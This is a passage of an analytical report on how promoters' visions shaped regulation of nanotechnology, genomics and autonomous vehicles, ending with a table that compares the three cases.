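Rip and others noticed that enthusiasts described nanotechnology as a new industrial revolution spanning a huge range of research when they were promising benefits, but as not very revolutionary when somebody asked about risk. If this is right, it could narrow planning, since governments would fund nanotechnology based on the first description and regulate it based on the second.

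The US debate of 2003 fits the claim well. Representative Michael Burgess told the House in November that the world was moving "from an age of miniaturization to an age of self-replication". The law Congress passed that autumn did not provide for a study of whether Drexler's kind of self-replication could work. That year, Congress authorised about $3.7 billion for nanotechnology research, while another commentator thought it "too early" to discuss the risks.

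Some of the inconsistency is only apparent, because different people were speaking. Smalley promised a golden era and rejected assemblers, but his position was consistent because he rejected them as a benefit as well as a danger. People also had different dates in mind. Selin (2006) points out that definitions of nanotechnology relied on what it would make possible, from drug delivery in the short term to machines that eat cancer cells. Someone could honestly believe that nanotechnology would transform manufacturing in thirty years and that this year's stain-resistant trousers were harmless.

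Some official texts also acknowledged novelty rather than playing it down. The National Research Council called nanomaterials a "double-edged sword" because the properties that make them useful might also make them toxic. The ETC Group and Swiss Re made the same argument, which is hard for promoters to rebut without weakening their own claims about the materials' benefits.

Until about 2003, promoters as a group seem to have talked about nanotechnology one way when discussing benefits and another when discussing risks. This difference then faded for particles, while self-replication stayed in speeches about benefits and largely out of risk research. A proper test would compare how novel the same speakers called the technology in each setting. Without one, the charge that individuals were two-faced is mostly unproven.

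### What regulators did about nanomaterials

Getting onto the agenda led to little regulation at first. The Environmental Protection Agency's share of the $3.7 billion was about $25 million, or 0.7%. Across all agencies, the government planned to spend $38.5 million of its roughly $1 billion nanotechnology budget for 2006 on research into environmental, health and safety effects.

Existing laws did not fit nanomaterials well. US chemicals law defines a substance by its molecular identity, so it was unclear whether a tiny particle of a familiar chemical counted as new. In principle, a company could patent the particle for its novel properties and still sell it as an existing substance because its chemistry was unchanged. The Food and Drug Administration might not know that a product used nanotechnology unless the manufacturer said so, and it had limited authority over cosmetics.

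Agencies mostly began by asking for information. The Environmental Protection Agency held a public meeting in June 2005 on a voluntary reporting scheme, and Britain's environment department, Defra, introduced one in 2006. Defra had already published a research programme, *Characterising the potential risks posed by engineered nanoparticles*. According to its foreword, many nanotechnologies posed no new health and safety risks. The Royal Society welcomed the cooperation between departments but wanted the government to involve more independent scientists and social scientists.

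Binding rules came later and mainly in Europe. Since 2013, cosmetics sold in the EU have had to include the word "nano" beside any nanomaterial in the ingredient list. Since 2020, companies registering chemicals in the EU have had to supply specific information about nanoscale forms. In the United States, a 2017 rule required manufacturers of certain nanoscale materials to report on them once.

The concern about particle toxicity has held up reasonably well. In 2014 the World Health Organization's cancer agency classified one type of carbon nanotube as possibly carcinogenic to humans, but it lacked the evidence to classify the other types. Nobody has built a self-replicating assembler of the kind Drexler described. A regulator who focused on particles rather than grey goo in 2004 would have little to regret so far, though some preparation for grey goo may still have been worthwhile.

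### Suppressed or sensibly set aside?

Drexler's supporters think molecular manufacturing is a real possibility that officials excluded for bad reasons. The New Atlantis argued in 2004 that lawmakers had voted for billions in nanotechnology funding because they believed in molecular manufacturing, and that nobody had made a scientific case against it that held up. Five years later, Adam Keiper wrote on the magazine's site that none of the federal money had gone to molecular manufacturing, not even to the exploratory experiments the National Research Council had called for. Drexler's explanation was that the field no longer needed him once its funding was secure.

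Jones replied to Keiper that this story was misleading at almost every point. Physics in water at the nanoscale is so different from everyday physics that living cells work on different principles from scaled-down gears and cogs, so they do not show that Drexler's mechanical designs would work. Researchers had used microscope tips to carry out chemical reactions, no doubt partly with federal money, and had found the method harder and less useful than people expected. Jones also estimated that the United States did only a quarter to a third of the world's nanotechnology research. The feud over Drexler hardly mattered in China, Korea or Japan, so American hostility alone cannot explain why nobody built an assembler.

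In 2007, the philosopher Alfred Nordmann objected more generally to what he called speculative ethics. Such arguments start by saying that if a technology became possible, it would have certain consequences. They end by dropping the "if" and treating those consequences as though they demand attention now. Nordmann thought that ethical concern is scarce and that imagined futures divert it from actual problems. Noema's essay makes much the same complaint about AI catastrophe.

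Here, though, the speculative worry about grey goo seems to have helped the practical one about particle toxicity. Press stories about Prince Charles and grey goo contributed to the British government's decision to commission the 2004 report, which made nanoparticles hard to ignore. There is also little sign that grey goo took money from toxicology, which received a few per cent of a large budget while officials were dismissing grey goo.

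Nordmann's argument is stronger against regulating assemblers than against testing whether they are possible. Leaving grey goo out of regulation was reasonable given the evidence in 2004, and measurable harm to the lungs deserved priority. The decision not to fund the experiments, if Keiper is right about it, is harder to defend. The experiments might have shown whether molecular manufacturing was plausible, and they would probably have cost very little compared with the $3.7 billion that Congress had authorised partly because of Drexler's promise.

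## Genomics: planning for a predictive medicine that came slowly

The Human Genome Project, a publicly funded international effort, began reading the three billion chemical letters of human DNA in 1990. Planners expected it to take 15 years and cost $3 billion, and the scientists finished two years early, in 2003. Its leaders also predicted how doctors would use the results, often with dates. From the start they paid for research on what might go wrong, and Congress later passed a law against one of the dangers they had named. Officials therefore prepared for the promised future, but much of the medicine came late or has not come.

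### Promises with dates

Francis Collins, who led the project, made the most specific forecasts. In *Medical and Societal Consequences of the Human Genome Project* (1999), he imagined a 23-year-old graduate with high cholesterol seeing a doctor in 2010 and learning from genetic tests which illnesses he was prone to and what he could do about them. The Office of Genomics and Disease Prevention, a US public health office, replied that little was being invested in the studies this would require.

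In *Implications of the Genome Project for Medical Science*, Collins, McKusick and Jegalian gave a fuller timetable. They thought predictive tests for many common conditions were likely by 2010. They expected that by 2020 there would be gene-based "designer drugs" for diabetes, high blood pressure and mental illness, and a molecular fingerprint of every tumour.

Politicians and companies went further. In the White House's *Remarks by the President* (2000), President Clinton predicted that doctors would increasingly cure Alzheimer's, diabetes and cancer by attacking their genetic roots. Craig Venter, president of Celera Genomics, which was racing the public project, said there was at least the potential to cut cancer deaths to zero "during our lifetimes".

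Company visions are hard to separate from public ones in genomics. *Personalised Medicine and the Economy of Biotechnological Promise* (Sturdy, 2017) explains that biotechnology firms had to attract investors long before they had products. Governments and charities were funding much the same research, so promises of profit and of public health were made together.

The 2010 forecast came true in a narrow sense. By then anyone could buy a genetic test for common conditions, but most people learned very little from the results. Collins and colleagues had expected five to ten genes, perhaps more, to be involved in diabetes. By 2024 researchers had linked more than 600 regions of the genome to type 2 diabetes, most with tiny effects. A variant that raises a 10% lifetime risk by a tenth brings it to 11%, which gives a doctor or an insurer little to act on.

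### Competing futures for pharmacogenetics

Pharmacogenetics is the use of genetic tests to develop and prescribe drugs. In *The Drugs Don't Work*, Hedgecoe and Martin studied the field in 2003, when almost no working technology was on the market. They identified two alternative visions of the field, each already built into research agendas, experimental technologies, the structure of the industry and ethical debate. They argued that these visions were shaping what the technology would become.

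Companies could design new drugs for patients with particular genes, or doctors could test patients before prescribing drugs already on sale. Sturdy found that by 2017 the first approach had done better, particularly in cancer. Manufacturers charged high prices for drugs with few patients, so the promised savings did not appear. Safer prescribing of old drugs, such as the blood thinner warfarin, had mostly not happened, because doctors lacked convincing evidence that testing helped and manufacturers did not want fewer people taking their products. These commercial motives could explain most of the difference, even if no vision had influenced anybody.

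American officials responded to the promise in different ways. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) added genetic information to warfarin's label in 2007. Two years later Medicare, the public insurer for older people, refused to pay for the genetic test outside clinical trials. In 2013, two large trials produced conflicting results, with a European one finding some benefit and an American one finding none.

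Officials could also read forecasts of slower progress. *Report blasts 'hype' over personalised medicines* (Chu, 2005) covered a report's forecast that pharmacogenetics was unlikely to become a reality within 15 to 20 years.

### Retelling an old promise

Brown and Michael's main case was xenotransplantation, the transplant of animal organs or tissue into people. They asked researchers, surgeons, patients' representatives and a regulator to recall what they had once expected. Nearly all described early promise followed by disappointment. One leading British company had expected clinical trials in 1996.

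Participants disagreed about whether newer fields, such as stem cells and pharmacogenomics, would face the same obstacles. People close to laboratory research tended to expect that they would. A kidney surgeon and the chair of a patients' organisation thought stem cells were different. The surgeon's reason was that putting a pig's kidney into a person was "unnatural". The sample was small, but it suggests that officials will hear more confidence from people who hope to use a technology than from those trying to make it work.

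The regulator also described how expectations had affected who sat on the committee overseeing the field. The committee had a transplant surgeon because everyone expected whole organs, but it had no neurologists, even though some researchers were interested in using animal cells in the brain. This is a small but direct example of a promise determining what expertise a regulator had.

Ten years on, Collins told Big Think that he hoped he had never claimed the draft genome sequence would transform medicine within a year or two. The dates he had published were indeed ten and twenty years away. But in *A genome story*, he then looked forward to benefits over "one or two decades—or however long it takes", which extended the forecast and removed its deadline. Joyner and Paneth (2019), in *Precision medicine's rosy predictions haven't come true*, assessed the predictions in his 1999 lecture and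 concluded that they had failed.

### Counting the drugs

In 2004 Paul Nightingale and Paul Martin tested the idea of a "biotech revolution" in medicine against data. Their abstract, reprinted in GMWatch's *The myth of the biotech revolution* (2004), reports that a range of outputs had not kept pace with research spending. In their main comparison, as described in BioEdge's *Is the biotech revolution a myth?*, worldwide spending rose tenfold while the number of new drugs stayed steady, so each dollar produced about 90% fewer drugs. Nightingale and Martin concluded that biotechnology was spreading slowly and incrementally, as most technologies do, and that much government policy assumed otherwise.

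The figures are good evidence that no revolution had happened by 2004, but poor evidence that biotechnology had not helped. Scannell finds that the number of new drugs per inflation-adjusted dollar of research fell about a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010. That is a halving roughly every nine years:

60 ÷ log₂(100) ≈ 60 ÷ 6.6 ≈ 9 years

The decline began decades before genomics, and without biotechnology it might have been steeper.

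Nightingale and Martin may also have measured too early. *Modeling timelines for translational science in cancer* argues that new cancer drugs emerge only once research on the underlying technologies has matured, so the delay is long but predictable. The decline Scannell described stopped around 2010. Collins helped find the cystic fibrosis gene in 1989, and in 2019 the FDA approved a drug combination suitable for about 90% of patients.

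This defence works better for the science than for the forecasts. If the delay was predictable, the forecasters could have allowed for it, and a health service that had budgeted for predictive medicine in 2010 would still have been wrong about the date. In 2003 the British government raised the possibility of genetically profiling every baby at birth, and its advisers recommended against it for the time being. In 2025 ministers announced a plan to sequence the DNA of every newborn in England within ten years.

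### How the ethics programme chose its questions

The project's programme on ethical, legal and social implications, known as ELSI, received 3% to 5% of the project's US budget. Nanotechnology's promoters later made similar commitments. A working group first chaired by the psychologist Nancy Wexler drew up ELSI's early agenda, and outside researchers applied for grants. Wexler came from a family with Huntington's disease, a fatal brain disorder caused by a mutation in a single gene. Almost everyone who inherits the mutation develops the disease. Huntington's illustrated the dangers of genetic prediction well, but genetic tests turned out to predict diabetes much less reliably.

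Collins listed four priorities in 1999: the use and interpretation of genetic information, bringing genetic technology into clinics, the conduct of genetics research, and education. In practice, according to Collins and colleagues, ELSI had concentrated on privacy, discrimination and education. These are mostly problems that arise if people take genetic tests and the results matter. Someone who expected the tests to disappoint would probably have asked different questions, such as what other health research the money could have paid for.

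*Bridging the Gaps* (López, 2004) reports a stronger charge from critics, that ELSI shielded the genome project from criticism instead of helping scientists negotiate with everyone else.

The most detailed evidence about ethicists' assumptions comes from research on pharmacogenetics rather than on ELSI's own grants. In *Bioethics and the reinforcement of socio-technical expectations*, Hedgecoe reviewed 52 articles on the ethics of pharmacogenetics. Ethicists wrote or co-wrote 38 of them, and only 13 of those 38 made more than a cursory argument for a position. Scientists had usually raised the ethical issues first, and one geneticist had discussed race, privacy and stigma in 1978.

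Many of the ethicists also accepted the scientists' forecasts. To support the claim that genetic testing would prevent harmful drug reactions, they cited a well-known study of how common such reactions were. As Hedgecoe points out, that study never mentioned genetics, and later research suggested that better prescribing could prevent about two-thirds of these reactions without any genetic test. An executive at the drug company Roche was more sceptical about the promised revolution than some of the ethicists.

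Hedgecoe relied on his impressions of the articles and left out books and ethics commission reports, where longer and more critical arguments may have appeared. ELSI also proposed a protection that would have worked whether or not genetic tests were accurate. In 1993 its insurance task force recommended that no information about past, present or future health should affect a person's access to health coverage.

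### The law of 2008

Congress eventually chose a narrower rule. Representative Louise Slaughter introduced the first version of the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act in 1995, and it passed in 2008 with one vote against it in the House and none in the Senate. It bars health insurers from using genetic information to refuse cover or set premiums, and employers from using it to hire, fire or promote. Genetic information includes family medical history as well as test results.

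Lawmakers wrote the Act for the future that Collins had described. In its findings, they predicted that genetics would allow earlier detection of illness, often before symptoms, and argued that people needed protection to take advantage of testing and new therapies. Venter had made the same argument at the White House, calling new laws "critical in order to maximize the medical benefits". Some people did decline testing because of such concerns. In studies at the National Institutes of Health, 32% of people offered a test for breast cancer risk turned it down, citing worries about privacy and health insurance.

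Evidence of actual discrimination was much scarcer. A 1992 study collected 41 reports of possible cases, mostly involving insurance, but the reports came in response to advertisements and could not show how common such cases were. In 2000 Mark Hall and Stephen Rich compared states with and without their own laws and found almost no well-documented cases in either group of health insurers asking for or using predictive test results. Employers had a worse record. A government laboratory in California had tested workers for the sickle cell trait without their knowledge, and in 2002 a railway company paid $2.2 million to settle a case about secretly testing employees with wrist injuries.

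The Act does not cover life, disability or long-term care insurance, the armed forces, or employers with fewer than 15 staff. It also does not protect people from discrimination based on an illness they already have. Congress knew about the insurance gap and made a political choice to leave it. Insurers argued that people who learned they were at high risk would buy more cover at ordinary prices. They had some evidence for this. In a 2005 study, people who learned that they carried a gene variant linked to Alzheimer's were almost six times as likely to change their long-term care insurance as those who received no result. Florida closed the insurance gap for its residents in 2020.

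The Act has had at least one use that its drafters probably did not imagine. In 2015 a jury awarded about $2.2 million to two warehouse workers whose employer had demanded cheek swabs to find out who was leaving faeces around the building. The judge held that the Act covered the swabs, even though they had nothing to do with predicting illness.

### 23andMe and the data left behind

23andMe began selling genetic tests directly to the public in 2007. Customers posted a saliva sample and received reports that eventually covered 254 diseases and conditions. In November 2013 the FDA ordered the company to stop marketing the health reports until it had authorisation. The agency worried that a false result for breast cancer risk could lead a woman to have needless surgery, and that customers might change their drug doses on their own. The company kept selling ancestry tests, and in 2017 the FDA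 authorised its first reports on the risk of particular diseases.

Because the FDA was regulating a medical device, it asked whether the results were accurate and what customers might do with them. It was not responsible for what happened to the database. The 2008 Act applied to insurers and employers, and the main federal health privacy law applied to insurers, doctors and hospitals. None of these rules dealt with a consumer company running out of money.

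23andMe filed for bankruptcy in March 2025, when it held data on about 15 million customers. Most people needed the test only once, and the company's attempts to turn its database into drugs had not made up for falling sales. In 2023, hackers had obtained information about 6.9 million customers. The database was one of the main assets creditors could sell.

Some planning for this situation existed, but it came from outside genomics. After a failed online toy shop tried to sell its customer list in 2000, Congress provided in 2005 for privacy ombudsmen in certain bankruptcy sales. The court appointed one for 23andMe. Starting in 2021, several states also passed privacy laws for consumer genetic testing, and 27 states and the District of Columbia sued to stop the company selling the data without customers' consent. A non-profit led by the company's co-founder, Anne Wojcicki, bought the business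 for $305 million and promised to honour its privacy policies. If a different buyer had won, customers would have depended heavily on the company's privacy statement, which allowed it to transfer their data in a bankruptcy.

An earlier warning came in 2009, when deCODE genetics went bankrupt. The company held DNA data on a large share of Iceland's population and also sold consumer tests.

The lack of planning for what happens to a genetic database when its owner fails is the best candidate for narrowing in the genomics case. Officials who expected genetic prediction to work well had reason to worry about discrimination by insurers, but little reason to consider what would happen to a company's database if prediction sold badly. Hedgecoe noticed a related gap in the pharmacogenetics articles, which had not addressed the storage of DNA for unspecified future uses. But this history does not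 prove that a more modest vision would have led Congress or the FDA to plan for bankruptcy, since legislators often ignore what happens to a company's data until the company fails.

### Prevention or misjudgement?

Supporters of the 2008 Act can reply that a successful ban leaves few cases to count. In its first decade, federal officials received roughly 200 to 350 complaints a year under the Act's employment rules, about 0.3% of the job discrimination complaints they handled. The low number could mean that the Act deterred employers, or that few of them wanted to discriminate on genetic grounds anyway. The Act's effect on health insurance is even harder to assess, because since 2014 the Affordable Care Act has barred insurers from charging people more for poor health of any kind. That rule achieved most of what ELSI's task force had recommended in 1993.

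Insurers could still legally use genetic information in some markets, such as life insurance in most American states. If the Act prevented real harm, discrimination should be common in those markets and focus on conditions that tests predict well, whereas it should be rare if lawmakers misjudged the threat. Hall and Rich's comparison of states suggests that lawmakers did misjudge it for health insurance in the 1990s, although so few people had taken genetic tests by then that insurers had little information to use.

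A Canadian survey published in 2009 suggests the opposite for Huntington's disease. Of 233 people at risk who had no symptoms, 40% reported discrimination, most often by insurers, and they blamed family history more than test results. These are self-reports, and some insurers may have had other reasons. Still, the fear of discrimination seems well founded for a disease whose inheritance doctors understood long before the Human Genome Project. There is much less evidence for the common diseases that featured in the project's promises. Life insurers' underwriting manuals would help settle the matter because they list which test results an insurer asks for and how much each one changes the premium.

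## Autonomous vehicles, and the three histories compared

Firms did a larger share of the promotion for autonomous vehicles than for nanotechnology or genomics, and they put the vehicles on public roads while officials were still working out how to regulate them. Much of the modern industry grew out of a desert race that DARPA, the US military's research agency, held in 2005 for vehicles that used sensors and software to drive themselves. Sebastian Thrun, whose team won, later founded Google's self-driving car project, now the company Waymo.

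### A car that needs nothing from its surroundings

In *The attachments of 'autonomous' vehicles*, Tennant and Stilgoe (2021) call the firms' vision the "narrative of autonomy", in which a computer replaces the error-prone human driver and nothing else has to change. Thrun spoke of a future without accidents or congestion. Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, said in 2015 that the company would reach complete autonomy in about two years, and in 2019 he predicted robotaxis for the following year. Waymo's stated goal was to take people from A to B "anytime, anywhere and in all conditions".

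Self-sufficiency mattered commercially. One developer explained that a firm could spend billions getting a single car to work and then copy it for almost nothing. A car that needs special traffic lights or paid helpers would cost more to deploy widely. The head of a start-up developing cars only for motorways found that investors took this limited goal as an admission that its engineers weren't good.

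Tennant and Stilgoe interviewed about 50 developers, researchers and policymakers between 2019 and 2021. In private, the developers described cars that needed a lot of outside support. Most needed maps accurate to the centimetre, and some needed clear white lines on the road. The cars also relied on people, including a team of 100 in India who labelled sensor data for one mapping specialist, and remote operators who helped when a driverless car got stuck. Some developers hoped that more data would remove these needs, while others planned to operate only in districts they had mapped. A few wanted simpler streets, with pedestrians crossing only at marked crossings.

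Jack Stilgoe, a London-based scholar of technology policy, had been making this argument for some time. *Seeing Like a Tesla* (Stilgoe, 2017) warned that cities would have to rebuild infrastructure so machines could read it, and urged policymakers to consider driverless cars from the many points of view within a city. *Machine learning, social learning and the governance of self-driving cars* (Stilgoe, 2018) discussed a 2016 Tesla crash and argued that "self-driving" was the wrong name for technology shaped by so many human assumptions.

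The interviews took place while firms were retreating from their earlier claims, so interviewees may have admitted more than they would have in 2016. The interviews are still good evidence of omission, because the developers themselves named what their public accounts left out. Showing omission is the first step in arguing that company visions narrowed the risks regulators considered.

### The 94% figure

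The best-known number in the debate came from the regulator that sets US vehicle safety standards, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). It investigated 5,470 crashes between 2005 and 2007, and researchers normally recorded a single "critical reason" for each, meaning the immediate reason for the event that led to the crash. NHTSA's *Critical Reasons for Crashes* (2015) reports that they assigned it to the driver in an estimated 94% of crashes, to the vehicle in 2% and to the environment in 2%. The same paper cautions that the critical reason is often just the last failure in a chain and should not be interpreted as the cause of the crash.

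If a speeding driver on a wide, unlit road hits a pedestrian crossing far from any crosswalk, investigators would probably assign the critical reason to the driver. But a narrower road, a street lamp or automatic brakes might each have prevented the collision, so the shares of crashes that different measures could prevent can add up to far more than 100%. The 94% figure is therefore very little help in estimating how many crashes better roads could prevent.

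Officials soon dropped the qualifications. Stanford CIS (2013), a law school research centre, had already traced an earlier 93% version of the figure to a 2008 NHTSA report that did not contain it, though readers could calculate it from the report's totals. In January 2016 NHTSA's head, Mark Rosekind, said at a motor show that human error was the critical factor in 94% of fatal crashes, according to FleetOwner's *The 94% number* (2016), although the survey had not been limited to fatal crashes. Transportation Secretary Elaine Chao repeated the claim in *Automated Driving Systems 2.0*, her department's 2017 federal guidance, and two sentences later called for rules that would encourage the technology rather than hamper it.

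Jennifer Homendy chairs the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent federal body that investigates transport accidents. In Streetsblog's *'It Ain't 94 Percent'* (2022), she said that NHTSA then put the figure on its web page about automated vehicles, and the industry began using it to argue that its cars would fix the problem. As with Britain's smart meters, the claim came from the government.

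In a January 2022 interview, published in Transport Topics' *NTSB's Homendy Calls DOT's Serious Crash Stat Misleading*, Homendy called NHTSA's continued use of the statistic dangerous. NHTSA removed it within days. The transport department then adopted a "safe system" approach, which covers roads, vehicles and regulation as well as drivers. The industry still makes the same argument, but without citing the number. In *Looking Under the Hood*, testimony to Congress for the industry's trade association, Farrah (2025) still presented the cars as a way to remove opportunities for human error.

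The figure overstated what automation alone could do. In *Self-driving vehicles could struggle to eliminate most crashes*, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, estimated that cars would avoid about a third of crashes if they only saw better than people and were never drunk or asleep. Avoiding the rest would mean programming cars to put safety ahead of speed and convenience, a choice that a firm or a regulator has to make.

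Homendy thinks the statistic relieved planners, engineers and regulators of responsibility. She may be right, but nobody seems to have shown that a particular road-safety measure lost its funding because of the statistic.

### What the SAE levels measure

SAE International, an engineering standards body, published its levels of driving automation in 2014. The levels classify how a person and a system divide the work of driving.

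| Level | Who does the driving |
|---|---|
| 0 | The person, perhaps with warnings or brief emergency help |
| 1 | The person, while the system either steers or controls speed |
| 2 | The system steers and controls speed, but the person must watch the road constantly |
| 3 | The system, in set conditions; the person must take over when asked |
| 4 | The system, in set conditions; it can reach a safe stop without a person taking over |
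| 5 | The system, anywhere a person could drive |

SAE meant the levels as categories, not as safety grades or stages of development, but developers often present them as a ladder with Level 5 at the top. A shuttle circling one car park and a taxi serving a whole city can both be Level 4, since the level does not measure how wide the "set conditions" are. One developer told Tennant and Stilgoe that the details of those conditions were "a bit proprietary". A car can also rely on remote staff for advice and still be Level 4.

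Governments nevertheless built policy on the levels. The 2017 US guidance covered Levels 3 to 5, according to a summary in Insurance Journal. The 2016 policy it replaced had also applied much of its advice to Level 2, so the new guidance left out a kind of car that people were already buying.

Level 2 cars turned out to need regulators' attention. In 2024 NHTSA closed an investigation of Autopilot, Tesla's Level 2 system, after finding at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by drivers apparently played a part. By then the agency had already turned its attention back to Level 2. *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation (Human Factors Concerns for L2-L5)* (Espeland, 2026) describes a June 2021 order requiring firms to report certain crashes at Level 2 as well as at Levels 3 to 5.

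This is the closest thing to a documented loss in the history of autonomous vehicles. The example is imperfect because NHTSA could order recalls of defective Level 2 cars throughout, and the department may simply have wanted shorter guidance.

### Whose future the plans described

The British government had backed driverless cars since 2013. In 2016 a House of Lords committee held an inquiry into them, and its call for evidence began from the government's aim of making the UK a world leader. Of the 85 contributors who sent written evidence, many had government funding for related work, and none was a major carmaker. The inquiry is therefore a better example of a state repeating its own vision than of companies imposing theirs.

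Researchers later coded 3,350 paragraphs of the inquiry's documents. About 10% addressed whether there should be driverless cars at all, and only 2% suggested that their desirability was debatable. Risks came up more often than benefits, but mostly as obstacles to overcome. Fifteen submissions said that human error played a part in most collisions, usually citing a figure of about 94%.

The committee did not accept all of this. One member, Lord Hennessy, worried that the inquiry would attract "evangelists for the future". In its final report, the committee warned that drivers might trust Level 3 cars too much, and reminded ministers that there were other ways to reduce road casualties.

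Some users were missing from the industry's visions too. InnovationAus covered an Australian review of 60 reports on autonomous vehicles, 11 of them from governments. The reviewers called one typical passenger in these visions "Pod Man", an able-bodied professional, often male, who rides alone. An official planning for Pod Man has little reason to ask who will help a wheelchair user into a driverless taxi. At a British consultation event, summarised in UKERC's *Public Views on Connected Autonomous Vehicles*, people's priorities also differed from those of policymakers and developers.

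### Risks that arrived from the road

On 18 March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software kept switching its classification of her between vehicle, bicycle and other object, and each time it discarded the record of her earlier movements. Uber had not designed the software to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. The safety driver was looking at a phone.

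The NTSB named the driver's inattention as the probable cause, and listed Uber's inadequate safety culture and Arizona's insufficient oversight among the contributing factors. Automation had created the conditions for this human error, because people are bad at supervising a machine that rarely fails, as the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in 1983.

The next major case involved Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors. On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her and stopped, then misclassified the collision as a side impact and pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise did not clearly tell officials about the dragging. California suspended its driverless permits three weeks later, partly for misrepresenting safety information. Cruise later agreed to pay $1.5 million over incomplete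 reports to NHTSA and $500,000 to settle a criminal charge over a false report. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

Crashes also drew attention to the staff who assist the cars remotely. In November 2023 Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, said that remote workers were assisting its vehicles 2% to 4% of the time. These workers usually advise the car instead of steering it, but a service can run short of them. When a power cut darkened traffic lights in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars sent so many requests for confirmation that replies came late, and stationary cars added to the congestion. Britain's Law Commission had examined a related practice, remote driving, in 2023. It identified problems with lost connections and with drivers' awareness of their surroundings, and advised against letting people drive British vehicles from abroad.

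Firefighters also complained that driverless cars got in their way. By August 2023, San Francisco's fire chief had counted 55 times that year when the cars had interfered with the department's work. State regulators approved wider paid robotaxi services the same month. Almost three years later, the US transport department was still urging developers to find a fix, according to Law360's *NHTSA Says AVs Must Stop Interfering With First Responders*. Crash statistics miss this risk because a robotaxi can block a fire engine without hitting anything.

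### How the law responded

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 regulates the car as part of a larger system. The government can authorise a vehicle as self-driving only for stated locations and circumstances, and a named company must be responsible for how it drives. Journeys with no responsible person on board need a licensed operator. Firms may not market a car as self-driving without authorisation, and withholding certain safety information is an offence. Under the Act, a self-driving vehicle is meant to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". Ministers expect the Act to be fully in force in the second half of 2027.

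Most of these ideas came from a joint report by the Law Commissions in January 2022, before the Cruise crash. British officials had heard much the same vision as American ones, and had promoted it themselves, but they still prepared for cars that depend on operators and for firms that keep secrets. They did have the advantage that few driverless cars were on their roads and that they could learn from Tempe.

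Congress has passed no comparable law. Federal agencies have mostly been removing requirements written for human drivers. Law360's *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles* reported that in June 2026 the transport department proposed to stop requiring brake pedals in autonomous vehicles. In July, Zoox, a robotaxi firm owned by Amazon, received the first commercial exemption for a driverless car. Reason's *The Trump administration just named a frontrunner in the robotaxi race* (2026) quotes the accompanying promise that safety regulations would evolve "as Zoox's technology advances".

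Rules on how well the computer must drive are further behind. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported in July that the administration was working on such rules in response to mishaps. The Office of Management and Budget's official entry describes a request for public comment on how to assess performance, with objective and repeatable tests to come later. A December report by the Chinese technology site IT之家, *美国无方向盘无踏板自动驾驶车辆联邦法规即将落地* (2026), says that NHTSA is developing the tests with an SAE consortium and has tried out junction scenarios with unnamed driving firms. It also predicts final rules on cars without manual controls before long. NHTSA has been asking since September why Tesla certified its Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals, without seeking an exemption. Tesla has kept expanding the service to new cities.

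States regulate some of what federal rules leave out. Since July 2026, California police have been able to issue a notice to the manufacturer when a driverless car breaks traffic law, and firms must direct their cars away from an emergency zone within two minutes of an official message. Texas, which had let driverless services operate with very little oversight, passed a law in 2025 requiring them to get state authorisation.

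### The firms' safety record

The firms' main promise has held up better than many critics expected. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, July 2026) compared driverless Waymo cars with human drivers in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin. Firms must report many minor scrapes that a person would never report to the police, so the study first estimated which crashes a person would normally have reported. Carrier Management (2026) gives the share as 22% of the 736 public-road crashes that happened with automation engaged, across all companies.

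Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles:

64 ÷ 50 = 1.28 crashes per million miles

Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower than the human drivers' rate of 4.06, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Streetsblog (2026) reports that its rate of crashes causing injury was 81% lower. Waymo's advantage ranged from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco, though differences in what gets reported to the police may explain some of the gap.

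These results come from insurers' researchers rather than Waymo, and they are hard to dismiss. If they held up across the country, delaying the technology would lead to more deaths, and an official who believed the firms in 2017 would have been right about an important safety benefit.

They don't cover everything, however. Waymo was the only company with usable mileage data, so nobody can calculate a rate for its rivals this way, and IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) says the federal monitoring system needs improvement. Fifty million miles is also too short a distance to judge deaths. Americans die on the roads at a rate of about 1.2 per 100 million vehicle miles, so a service exactly as dangerous as the average driver would expect 0.6 deaths over that distance. Its chance of recording none at all would be

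e^−0.6 ≈ 55%

Streetsblog objects that human driving is far too low a standard. Homendy says she is 18 times safer on her commuter train than in a car. Her figure isn't directly comparable with Waymo's, but it fits a different vision of the future, in which fewer people travel by car.

Waymo achieved its safety record in cities it had mapped, with remote staff on call. Its results therefore support firms' promises about safety much more than their promises about self-sufficiency.

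### Comparing the three histories

| | Nanotechnology | Genomics | Autonomous vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who promoted the vision | Drexler, then science agencies, with firms' support | Publicly funded scientists, politicians and biotechnology firms | Technology firms and transport departments |
| What planning left out | A required study of molecular manufacturing; particle toxicity at first | What happens to a genetic database when its owner fails | Partly automated cars for a time; remote staff; blocked emergency vehicles |
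| What brought it back | Review committee, for manufacturing; campaigners, animal studies and a reinsurer, for particles | 23andMe's bankruptcy | Crashes, accident investigators and fire departments |
| Whether it mattered | Little so far for manufacturing; moderately for particles | Potentially, for about 15 million customers | Yes: deaths and injuries, alongside fewer crashes for Waymo |

In all three cases governments helped to build the vision, and for driverless cars they even supplied the statistic most often used to promote it. Officials and firms repeated each other's promises until it became difficult to tell who had made them first. It is therefore too simple to say that companies create these visions and officials adopt them.

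In both genomics and autonomous vehicles, officials gave more thought to what would happen if the technology worked as promised than to what would happen if it sold badly or worked only with a lot of help. Nanotechnology fits this pattern poorly, because Congress dropped a study of the most ambitious version of it.

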